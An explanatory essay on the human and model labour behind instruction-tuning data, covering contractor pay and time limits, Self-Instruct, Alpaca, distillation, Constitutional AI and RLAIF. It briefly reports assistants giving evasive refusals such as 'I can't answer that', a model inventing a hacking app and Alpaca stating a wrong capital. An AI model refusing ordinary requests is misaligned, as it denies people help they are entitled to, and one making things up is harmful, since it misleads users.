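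For professionals working in 2026, the questions have become hard to write too. For *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) interviewed more than 30 people who make training data. Some of their projects accept only "stumpers", requests that make the current model fail. One contractor, who was trying to make models fail with an inventory dashboard, said the job sounds easy but is really difficult. A model may solve advanced physics problems but tell a traveller to change between two rail lines that never meet. Writers have to search for these gaps, and the search takes longer as better models close some of them.

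The writer also has to know the answer, and a shorter time limit can't speed that up. Halfway through its contest, Databricks let employees answer colleagues' questions if they chose ones they could reasonably be expected to get right. That rule reduces errors but leaves gaps wherever the staff have no expertise. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company's chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said the contributors were mostly men at a technology company, with very few doctors or musicians.

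Languages raise the same problem. OpenAI's data was at least 96% English. OpenAssistant collected messages in 35 languages, but most were in English or Spanish. Spanish was so common because well-known figures in Spanish machine learning had promoted the project. Wang and colleagues gathered 576 tasks in languages other than English, but they asked crowdworkers to comment only on the English tasks because good crowdworkers in other languages were hard to find. Extra hours from the existing team do not help much when a project adds a language or a profession, so it has to recruit new writers and then new reviewers who can judge their work.

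Reviewing instruction data can take more effort than writing it. Volunteers completed about nine jobs for every assistant reply in the OpenAssistant data. At most about a quarter of the 625,000 jobs produced a message that stayed in the dataset. The rest produced labels, rankings and messages that others later removed.

Skipping these checks is risky, as figures in *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) show. In one dataset, 4,048 crowdworkers marked whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, and individual workers matched the reference label between 9% and 100% of the time. In another, comments were sorted by emotion by 82 trained raters, whose quality varied little. Software can partly make up for unreliable workers. The method in *REALM* estimates each worker's reliability during training, without any reference labels, and gives less weight to labels from unreliable workers.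 On the three datasets where worker quality was uneven, it beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. But it works only when every answer comes from a fixed list, so it can help with labels such as "attack or not" but not with grading bear stories.

Finally, some of the work has to be redone. OpenAI's instructions changed during the project as researchers corrected confusing passages and decided what they wanted to measure. They stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because that required too much guessing about how someone would use it. They also changed the labels they collected, so some prompts lack some labels. In a larger change, contractors put helpfulness first when they made the training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. Data written to put helpfulness first does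 little to teach a model when to refuse, so a developer who switches to the later priorities needs new examples.

A new model can also make old rankings less useful. OpenAssistant trained its reward models on rankings of answers that people had written, while OpenAI used rankings of its own models' answers. OpenAI then saw uniform improvement from reinforcement learning, but OpenAssistant did not. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the source of the ranked answers explains at least part of the difference, and they planned to collect new rankings of their own models' answers. If they are right, people need to rank answers again after each large change to a model.

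### Hours needed for 10,000 demonstrations

These records allow a rough estimate of the labour in a dataset about the size of InstructGPT's. Let $N$ be the number of demonstrations, $w$ the hours to invent and answer one request, $r$ the hours to review it, $a$ the share that reviewers accept, and $m$ the extra time for training, guidelines and management as a share of the rest. The total number of hours is

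$$H = N \cdot \frac{w + r}{a} \cdot (1 + m)$$

The three cases below assume that reviewers accept 90% of the work, writers redo the other 10% from scratch, and management adds 20%. A working year is 1,800 hours.

| Kind of demonstration | Writing | Review | Total hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short general answer | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 4,400 | 2.5 |
| Professional task, tight limit | 3.5 hours | 1 hour | 60,000 | 33 |
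| Professional task, generous limit | 8 hours | 1 hour | 120,000 | 67 |

The 15 minutes for a short answer is a guess, based on demonstrations of a sentence or two plus the time to think of a request. Five minutes for review is probably not too high. A screenshot of OpenAI's labelling tool shows a timer at 5 minutes 39 seconds on the third of 11 pages, although OpenAI may have staged it. The longer writing times are limits from the project of one retail expert, who told ifeng that it allowed eight hours per task at first, then five, then three and a half. She had to invent a request that the model would fail, so these limits may be longer than a professional needs for an ordinary demonstration.

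Forty people working 40 hours a week would finish the short answers in about three weeks. The professional tasks would take the same team about nine months under the tight limit and nearly a year and a half under the generous one. Writing time accounts for almost all of this difference. Raising the acceptance rate from 90% to 100% would save only a tenth of the hours, and eliminating management would save a sixth. At $45 an hour, wages for the professional tasks would come to $2.7 million even under the tight limit.

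More people can finish the work sooner, but the total labour stays the same. If Databricks' employees also took 15 minutes per pair, each spent about 45 minutes on the contest, for a total of 3,750 hours. A developer who accepts LIMA's argument that a thousand good examples are enough could divide every total in the table by ten. The professional cases would still take one person between three and seven years.

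### Who does the work and on what terms

The best-known workers in this history classified harmful text rather than writing demonstrations. TIME reported that Richard Mathenge and dozens of colleagues in Kenya began this work about a year before ChatGPT's launch, and spent months reading and classifying hate speech, violence and descriptions of sexual abuse through Sama, an outsourcing company. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023), which summarises an earlier TIME investigation, gives their pay as $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped to develop a tool that tags harmful text. Sama describes itself as an "ethical AI" company that has helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. The work was part of making ChatGPT safe, so it belongs in the cost of alignment, but these wages can't be used to estimate the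 price of a written answer.

InstructGPT's contractors seem to have been more content. OpenAI sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Most were under 35, and the largest groups came from the Philippines and Bangladesh, followed by the United States. Seventeen agreed that their pay was fair and two were neutral, while about a third found the task repetitive. However, fewer than half the team answered, and the survey came from their employer.

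*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, gives a much worse picture. The union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Someone who works the median hours at the median wage and waits another eight hours a week unpaid earns less than $12 an hour overall. A union survey may attract people with grievances, and the respondents included people who rate search results as well as people who train chatbots.

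Of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% regularly received tasks they had not had enough training for. Both practices save the employer money on the task, but they lead to errors that a later reviewer has to correct or that affect the finished model.

In 2025 and 2026, data companies were recruiting lawyers, bankers, screenwriters and people with PhDs. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works well for code, but no program can test whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. Developers therefore pay professionals to write detailed rubrics for their own fields and ideal answers that meet them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that rates can exceed $150 an hour.

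Much of the ifeng feature concerns Mercor, a data company in San Francisco that has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. Katya, a former journalist who had lost her marketing work to automation, found it through an advertisement for writing at $45 an hour or more. On her first project, several hundred people made up requests that a user might send to a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. She liked the job, but it stopped after two days and Mercor then cancelled it. A later project was almost the same, except that she had to write requests the model couldn't answer well, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

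Nearly everyone interviewed described this pattern of growing demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. Mercor calls the largest tasks "world-building". A team of consultants or lawyers plays the staff of an invented company and produces a hundred or more documents, such as emails and financial forecasts. A second team uses these to set problems that a model can't solve, then writes the rubrics and ideal answers. One participant recalled working several 16-hour days in a row on the documents alone.

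High hourly rates do not guarantee a high income. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. This averages about $133 each, or three hours' work at Katya's starting rate. Individual earnings vary widely, but the average fits the workers' accounts of waiting for tasks that run out within minutes of appearing.

Official time records may also miss some of the labour. A program called Insightful logged the activity of Chris, a television writer, to the second, and he could lose pay for time it classed as unproductive. After seeing colleagues disappear from projects when they exceeded the time limit, he began reading instructions with the timer off. When a task took too long, he stopped the clock and finished it unpaid. A developer looking at the log would conclude that the task fits the limit, and could reasonably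 lower the next one. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to prevent cheating, by which they mean the use of AI.

### Contractors who use chatbots

All the data companies in the ifeng feature forbid contractors from using chatbots for the work, because customers are paying for verified human expertise. Staff describe removing AI-written text as a constant battle. The retail expert said she broke the rule when her limit fell to three and a half hours. She turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they would fail. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, had it rewrite the text to seem more human.

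Unpaid projects had to guard against the same thing. Databricks told its employees not to use generative AI for questions or answers. OpenAssistant's organisers put considerable effort into stopping people from copying answers, but Kilcher and colleagues concede that some users may have entered text automatically. They could count only the messages marked as synthetic, which were 8,576, or about 5% of the total.

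None of these accounts shows how common undeclared chatbot use is, but they suggest why it may be growing. A tighter limit gives contractors a stronger reason to ask a chatbot for help, and chatbots have become better at helping. Monitoring software can't record what someone does after switching it off, and a reviewer who looks for typical AI phrasing will miss text that a second chatbot has disguised. When chatbot use goes undetected, the developer pays a professional's rate for text that a model partly wrote and records it as human-written.

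## Experiments in which a model writes the instructions and answers

Data companies forbid their contractors to use chatbots, but researchers have openly tested using models to write training data since December 2022. That month, two groups published instruction datasets written almost entirely by OpenAI's models. Later methods also relied on model-written data but changed the source of the requests, the source of the answers and how much people contribute at the start.

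### Self-Instruct step by step

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had the base model GPT-3 write the data for its own fine-tuning. Wang had earlier led *Super-NaturalInstructions*, which gathered 1,616 tasks from contributors. For *Self-Instruct*, the researchers and their labmates wrote only 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. If each task took 15 minutes, the whole set would have taken about 44 hours.

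A base model given a list of questions tends to continue it with more questions instead of answering them. This tendency makes the model a poor chatbot, but the method uses it to generate new questions.

In each round, a program draws eight instructions from a pool, six written by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier. One of the human-written seed tasks is to decide whether a document supports a claim, answering "Support" or "Unsupport". The program numbers the eight instructions under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the prompt at "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list until it reaches Task 16, so each round produces at most seven new instructions. One instruction that GPT-3 wrote was to find out whether a text is for or against abortion.

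The program then checks whether the new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of answers. It prompts GPT-3 with 31 seed tasks, each labelled "Yes" or "No", and GPT-3 fills in the label for the new task. The document task is one of the examples labelled "Yes", and the abortion task is also a classification task.

Next, GPT-3 writes an example of the task. For most tasks, it writes an input and then the answer. With classification tasks, this order produced data skewed toward one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences that had none. For these tasks, the program therefore has GPT-3 write the label first and then a text that fits it. The prompt again includes the document task as an example. The label "Unsupport" comes first, followed by a passage in which economists expect only a modest fall in house prices,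 and the claim that the market will soon crash. For the abortion task, GPT-3 wrote the label "Pro-abortion" and then a sentence expressing the belief that women should have the right to choose.

Finally, the program filters the results. It compares each new instruction with every instruction in the pool, using a measure of shared wording called ROUGE-L. If the two instructions have $m$ and $n$ words, and the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both has length $L$, then

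$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The shared words need not be next to each other. A new instruction joins the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. For example, the document task in the prompt for writing examples has 11 words, so a copy that changed only "document" to "article" would score 0.91, and the program would drop it. The program also discards instructions that mention images or graphs, repeated examples, and examples that give different answers to the same input.

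After many rounds, the pool held 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, and the answers averaged 19 words. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data. Generating the data cost about $600 in OpenAI fees, and the fine-tuning cost $338.

### What GPT-3 gained from its own examples

Much of the data was wrong. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. Every part was valid in 54% of the examples. In one example, GPT-3 answered the instruction "What is your salary?" with computer code that returns a salary. Wang and colleagues argue that flawed examples are still useful because most have the right format or are partly correct.

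To test the tuned model, the researchers wrote 252 requests like those users make, on topics such as email, social media and programming. Two of the request writers graded the answers without knowing which model had produced each one. *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025) gives one grader's counts, and the other grader's results followed the same pattern.

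| Version of GPT-3 | Satisfying | Acceptable, minor flaws | Both, as share of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Tuned on T0's academic tasks | 44 | 31 | 30% |
| Tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 74 | 30 | 41% |
| Tuned on Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions | 83 | 54 | 54% |
| Tuned on Self-Instruct | 112 | 49 | 64% |
| InstructGPT-001 | 128 | 45 | 69% |
| InstructGPT-002 | 168 | 40 | 83% |
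| InstructGPT-003 | 192 | 30 | 88% |

InstructGPT-001 is the fairest comparison because OpenAI had tuned it on human demonstrations, whereas later versions used more data or additional methods. The self-taught model came within five points of it. On this test, training on GPT-3's own noisy text produced most of the improvement that training on contractors' writing had. The evidence is weaker because the graders had also designed the method and written the test. By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI's InstructGPT-003 was 24 points ahead of the self-taught model.

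Adding the human-written academic tasks made the model worse at these requests but raised its score on an academic test from 39.9 to 51.6. Ouyang and colleagues had seen the same mismatch between academic tasks and what customers ask for.

Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of data. When they trained the model on the 175 seed tasks alone, 31.0% of its answers earned the top grade. The full set raised this to 44.4%, with almost no gain beyond 16,000 instructions. They then kept the same instructions but had a better model, InstructGPT-003, rewrite all the answers, which raised the share to 54.4%.

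In the main experiment, GPT-3 was trained on its own output, so the training could mostly just make it do more reliably what it could already do when its prompt contained worked examples. The last experiment was distillation, because InstructGPT-003, a stronger model, wrote the answers used to train GPT-3. The data could therefore contain answers that GPT-3 would not have produced.

Training a model on its own output also requires the model to be fairly good already. In *REFINE-AF*, Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) ran Self-Instruct with three small open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. After training on 15,000 of their own instructions, the models scored between 6.0 and 6.4 on the academic test on which GPT-3 had risen from 6.8 to 39.9. Reinforcement learning with automatic scores for the examples raised the results only to between 6.1 and 6.6. The small models' instructions often resembled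 those of the much larger GPT-3, which suggests that the answers were the weak part. The two studies used different training settings, though, so model size may not explain the whole gap.

### Stronger authors for the answers

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, reduced the human contribution to 15 examples, which they estimate take about an hour to write. Their prompt showed three of these to davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, and the model wrote a fourth. The program sampled words more randomly when generating tasks, for variety, and always took the most probable token when generating answers, for accuracy. This produced 68,478 examples, which grew to 240,670 when a model rephrased each instruction.

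They then trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, on 64,000 of the examples and compared it with the same model trained on 64,000 examples from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. The model trained on human-made data scored slightly higher on that dataset's own test, 54.0 against 51.9. The one trained on model-written data scored higher on LMentry, a test of basic language skills, 42.0 against 34.6, and the rephrased instructions raised that to 50.7. Yet only 56.5% of the 200 model-written examples the researchers checked were correct, nearly the same share as in Self-Instruct. About half of the faulty examples had a wrong answer, and most of the others had an input that did not fit the task.

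In a smaller experiment, Honovich and colleagues trained T5 on 2,000 examples at a time, changing only which model wrote the instructions and which wrote the answers.

| Author of the instructions | Author of the answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| Base GPT-3 | davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| Base GPT-3 | Base GPT-3 | 4.1 |

The base model could invent tasks almost as well as the tuned one, but its answers were useless as training data. They often began correctly and then became repetitive or went off topic, because the model did not stop when the answer was complete. Self-Instruct had got usable answers from a base model, probably because its prompts included example answers and the program cut off the text where the next task began. OpenAssistant's volunteers had also found questions easier to write than answers.

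The method became widely known through *Alpaca*, a project at Stanford. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct and had OpenAI's davinci-003 write everything else. They dropped the separate treatment of classification, asked for 20 instructions in each prompt and kept one example per instruction. They got 52,000 examples for less than $500, or about a cent each. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

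Five of the students involved then compared Alpaca's answers with davinci-003's without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and davinci-003 89 times. Taori and colleagues were surprised that such a small model could match davinci-003, and warned that the test was limited in scale and variety. Alpaca also made things up more often than davinci-003. For example, it named Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which has not been the capital since 1974. A preference test with short requests can't show whether Alpaca had acquired davinci-003's abilities or mainly its writing style.

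The $600 total is correct for the data and fine-tuning, but both depended on earlier spending. Meta had paid to train LLaMA, and OpenAI had paid people to write and rank the answers that davinci-003 learned from. Stanford released Alpaca for academic research only, partly because of the same OpenAI terms that led Databricks to have its employees write new data.

### Harder requests, borrowed answers and empty prompts

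A model that continues a list of simple tasks will mostly write more simple tasks. *WizardLM* (2023) addresses this with Evol-Instruct, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites an instruction to make it more complex. A request for a packing list could become a request for a packing list for two weeks in three climates with a ten-kilogram limit. The paper argues that people struggle to write hard instructions, so the method is meant to fix a weakness in human data as well as reduce its price. A LLaMA model trained on the resulting data reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's level on 17 of 29 skills, with GPT-4 as the judge. People preferred its answers to ChatGPT's on the most complex part of the test, although it still lagged behind in other respects.

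Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *FANNO*, compared the variety of instructions that several methods produced. They used each method to expand the 175 Self-Instruct seeds to 5,000 instructions, then counted the distinct verb-object pairs, such as "write" and "letter". Self-Instruct produced 60 pairs and WizardLM's method produced 997. They achieved much of the same increase, to 755 pairs, by rewording the prompt to label its examples as counterexamples and adding "Please think differently".

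The web contains many well-written passages that would make good answers to the right instructions. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta had a model write those instructions. They fine-tuned LLaMA in reverse on 3,200 highly ranked answers from OpenAssistant, so that it learned to produce the instruction from the answer. This model then wrote an instruction for each of 502,133 passages from the web.

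Many of these pairs were poor. A web passage may be an advertisement, or the invented question may not fit it. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second LLaMA model on the same 3,200 examples, this time to answer instructions, and had it rate each pair on a five-point scale. They fine-tuned it on the best pairs, had the improved model rate all the pairs again, and kept 41,821, or about 8%. Without this selection, adding more pairs did not improve the trained model.

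The 65-billion-parameter version, called Humpback, won 83.7% of comparisons with davinci-003, as judged by GPT-4. LIMA, trained on 1,000 hand-selected examples, won 62.7%, and a model trained on 9,000 OpenAssistant examples won 71.8%. No stronger model had written any of Humpback's data. Adding more high-quality pairs kept improving the result, which Li and colleagues saw as evidence against the view that a few thousand good examples are enough.

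This method did less well in later tests. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 10,000 Humpback examples and got a win rate of 0.8% against a much stronger model, compared with 3.2% for LIMA's data. This may be because a passage that someone wrote for another purpose is no longer the better answer once a good teacher model is available. In other experiments, they made instructions from web documents. Using the document itself as the answer gave an average of 56.1 on four academic tests, while having a tuned model answer from its own knowledge gave 58.2.

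*Magpie* (2024) removes even the seed examples. A program gives a tuned model only the part of the chat template that opens a user's message, and the model continues with a message that a user might have sent. The program then puts this message into the template, and the model answers it.

Models trained on at most 400,000 such pairs did better than official tuned models whose developers had used more than 10 million examples and preference training. They were weaker on reasoning because few of the teacher's messages required it, and the researchers had to add a separate set of reasoning examples. The comparison also makes the method look more efficient than it is, because a tuned model can produce realistic requests and good answers only after its developer has put it through the larger training. The 400,000 pairs pass on part of the benefit of that training.

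### Teachers that write and teachers that score

Nothing in the mathematics of fine-tuning depends on who wrote the answers. Let $q(C \mid I)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $C$ to instruction $I$, and let $p(C \mid I)$ be the student's probability for the same answer. If a developer collects many answers from the teacher and fine-tunes the student on them, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{C \sim q}\left[-\log p(C \mid I)\right] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

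The left side is the ordinary loss for instruction fine-tuning, averaged over the teacher's answers. On the right, $H(q)$ measures how much the teacher's answers vary, and training the student doesn't change it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are equal. Lowering the ordinary loss therefore moves the student towards the teacher. If contractors had written the answers, $q$ would describe the contractors instead, and the rest of the formula would be the same. Lambert gives this derivation and concludes that this form of distillation reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

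The student model therefore has the same problem whether people or another model wrote its training answers. During training it always continues text it did not write, but in use it has to continue its own. After one slightly odd token, it is in a position the training data did not cover, and it is more likely to go wrong again. Lambert compares this to a result about machines that learn by imitation, where the total error can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the error. The result is only an analogy for language models, but it suggests why the problem matters more as answers get longer.

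In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it. The teacher reads the student's text and works out how probable it would have considered each token at that point. If $s_t$ is the instruction plus the answer so far, and $a_t$ is the token the student wrote next, the score of that token is

$$A_t = \log q(a_t \mid s_t) - \log p(a_t \mid s_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the token less probable at that position. If the student gave 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the score is about 1.1, and training makes the token more probable. The student therefore gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. In the imitation analysis, this means the total error grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence.

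This method needs instructions but no demonstrations. It scores every token, so it gives much more detailed guidance than reinforcement learning with a single score for the whole answer. Averaged over the student's answers, the scores reduce $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, which has the two models in the opposite order from the divergence that ordinary fine-tuning reduces. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for neglecting anything the teacher might write, so the student spreads its probability widely. The student tends to settle on the teacher's most typical answers under on-policy distillation, because the penalty is for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

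Not everyone can use this method, because the teacher has to assign probabilities to the student's exact tokens. The two models must therefore normally divide text into tokens in the same way. Someone who can only buy a competitor's finished answers can fine-tune on them, but can't get these probabilities. Lambert says this is one reason the method thrives among models from the same developer.

Lambert names DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from 2026, among the models whose developers use this method to merge several specialist models into one student. For each prompt, the developer can set how much weight each teacher's scores get. This lets separate teams work on separate skills.

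A developer with the strongest model in the world has no better model to train it on. One solution is to give the same model extra information, then train it to produce similar output without that information. When Cursor trained its coding model, Composer 2.5, a judge checked the model's attempts for common bugs. When the judge found one, it inserted a hint into the text, and the training moved the model's output without the hint towards what it would have written with it. Self-Instruct did something similar with worked examples, which were in GPT-3's prompt when it wrote the training data but not when users later asked it questions.

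### Why better teachers made such a difference

Lambert argues that synthetic data only became dependable with models of GPT-4's class, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 were not reliable enough to write or supervise it. Alpaca shows that weaker teachers could produce a passable chatbot, so the change was probably one of degree. Li and colleagues measured part of it. For each dataset they fitted the win rate $w$ of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to the number of examples $N$:

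$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

A larger $\alpha$ means that the win rate rises faster as the developer adds data.

| Dataset | Author of the answers | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | People on the web, after selection by a model | 6.95 |
| WizardLM | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 5.69 |
| Alpaca with new answers | GPT-4 | 5.40 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 4.43 |
| LIMA | Web authors and researchers | 2.86 |
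| Alpaca | An earlier OpenAI model | 1.99 |
| FLAN v2 | Academic datasets | 0.22 |

Replacing Alpaca's original answers with GPT-4's raised its score from well below that of the volunteers' data to above it. GPT-4 was also the judge and may have favoured answers in its own style. But there is good reason to expect a stronger teacher model to improve the data, because almost half of the examples in Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions were faulty. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and can also be used to filter out bad examples.

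Zhu and colleagues came close to a direct test by running Self-Instruct again with a modern teacher, the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. Llama-3-8B trained on 10,000 of these examples had a win rate of 18.9%, after a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, compared with 3.3% when it was trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The new teacher was a small open model that its developers had trained mostly on text from other models. By 2024, a free model could generate better training examples than the commercial one that Stanford had paid for in 2023.

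Better teacher models also made much longer answers possible. By Lambert's count, Alpaca has about 190 tokens per prompt and Tülu 3's dataset about 500. OpenThoughts 3, a set of worked reasoning problems from 2025, has more than 8,000. Few projects could pay people to write over a million solutions of that length. Companies with closed models have since stopped showing customers their models' full reasoning, so people who want to train on full reasoning more often use open models as teachers.

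### What people still contribute

| Method | Who writes the instructions | Who writes the answers | Direct human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 175 worked tasks and the filtering rules |
| Unnatural Instructions | davinci-002 | davinci-002 | 15 examples, plus a few for the rephrasing |
| Alpaca | davinci-003 | davinci-003 | The same 175 tasks |
| Evol-Instruct | A model, by rewriting | A model | A starting set of instructions |
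| Backtranslation | LLaMA | People on the web | 3,200 examples from volunteers and 502,133 web passages |
| Magpie | A tuned model | The same model | No seed examples |
| On-policy distillation | Any source | The student | Choice of prompts and teachers |

The seed examples have become the easiest part to replace. Zhu and colleagues started with two sets, one of 175 tasks written by people and one of 750 tasks that a model had written from web documents, and expanded each to 10,000 instructions. An automatic scorer rated the quality of the results almost the same, at 5.27 and 5.30. People had still written the web documents and the lists of task types and difficulty levels that guided the model.

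Human checking is harder to remove. Wang and colleagues, and Honovich and colleagues, had to read samples of their data to find out that nearly half of it was faulty, and researchers discovered Magpie's shortage of reasoning tasks only by testing the trained models. Each of these jobs took a few researchers a short time, whereas OpenAssistant needed thousands of volunteers. However, every method that uses a tuned teacher model also relies on the people whose demonstrations and rankings were used to train it. Their work costs the next developer almost nothing, as long as the teacher can already do what the student needs to learn.

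## Experiments in which a model judges the answers

InstructGPT's contractors wrote answers and ranked them. If a model takes over only the writing, the developer still needs people to judge answers in every round of preference training. With AI feedback, a model does the judging too. Anthropic published the first experiment of this kind in December 2022, the same month Self-Instruct appeared.

### Constitutional AI in two stages

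In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking anyone to label harmful answers. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback only for helpfulness, so it would also help with dangerous requests. They replaced the labels with short principles in plain English, which they called a constitution.

In one example from "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which it made up. A program then adds a written instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and the model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The program next instructs the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the new answer, the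 model strongly advises against hacking and mentions possible legal trouble. The program joins this answer to the user's original request and leaves out everything in between, which produces a demonstration like those that contractors wrote for InstructGPT.

The program made four rewrites for each request, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. The first rewrite removed most of the harm, and the benefit of later ones was harder to see. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the criticism made hardly any difference, but Bai and colleagues kept it because it may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. They then fine-tuned a base model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

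In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each provocative request. A separate judging model receives the conversation, a principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. One principle is to prefer the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The program reads the probabilities that the judging model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. If these are 0.60 and 0.15, dividing the first by their sum gives a preference of $p = 0.8$ for answer A.

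These preferences train a reward model, as human rankings did for InstructGPT. If the reward model gives the two answers scores of $r_A$ and $r_B$, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss is smallest when the gap between the scores, $r_A - r_B$, equals $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. That is about 1.4 for $p = 0.8$ and 4.6 for $p = 0.99$, so a very confident judge produces a reward model with very strong preferences. When Bai and colleagues had the judging model reason in writing before it chose, $p$ was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme answers. They restricted $p$ to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the target gap to about 0.4, and the chatbot's behaviour improved.

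### The human labels it removed and kept

| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Requests for ordinary help, for fine-tuning | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons of how helpful answers are | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons of how harmful answers are | None | 182,831 |
| Principles | 16 for rewriting, 16 for comparing | None |

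Each of the 16 comparison principles therefore replaced more than 11,000 human judgements. If a person needed two minutes per judgement, all of them would have taken about 6,100 hours, or more than three working years. People still made every comparison of helpfulness, and the starting model had also learned from human feedback. Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 further comparisons to test the trained models.

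In those tests, the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than the ones trained on human labels for harm. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the second group, which was judged by a different rule from the one used to label its training data. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers only which answer was less harmful, and they often chose evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer answers that explained the objection.

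That mismatch also explains much of the method's appeal. When OpenAI changed its priorities for InstructGPT, its human-made data still reflected the old ones. Bai and colleagues could instead rewrite a principle and run the judging model again. They did this when too much training made their chatbot harsh, or led it to add "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to answers about racism. Principles that discouraged overreaction seemed to help, although the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

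### Human and AI feedback on the same tasks

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a more direct comparison at Google. They trained two chatbots from the same starting model with the same method, but people labelled the preferences for one and a larger Google model, PaLM 2 L, labelled them for the other. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation and holding a harmless one. Human evaluators judged the results.

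| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against fine-tuning only | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against fine-tuning only | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between human and AI feedback was statistically significant. For harmless conversation, the evaluators judged each answer separately and rated 64% harmless after fine-tuning only, 76% after human feedback and 88% after AI feedback. The human labels for this task came from Anthropic's early data collection, which had also produced labels favouring evasive replies, so the two studies' results on harmlessness are not fully independent.

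The judge did not have to be larger than the chatbot. When the researchers used a model of the chatbot's own size to label summaries, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from fine-tuning alone 68% of the time. In another version, the judging model scored each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. That version won 74% of comparisons on summaries and 66% on helpful conversation. It also needs no new rankings as the chatbot's answers change.

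Combining human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone. Lee and colleagues thought other ways of combining them might still work. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, so equal quality was already a good result for AI feedback.

These tasks were fairly easy to judge. A reader can check a summary against a short post, and most people would recognise a rude or dangerous reply. The experiment does not show whether a model can judge a tax opinion as well as a tax lawyer can.

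### Rubrics graded by a model

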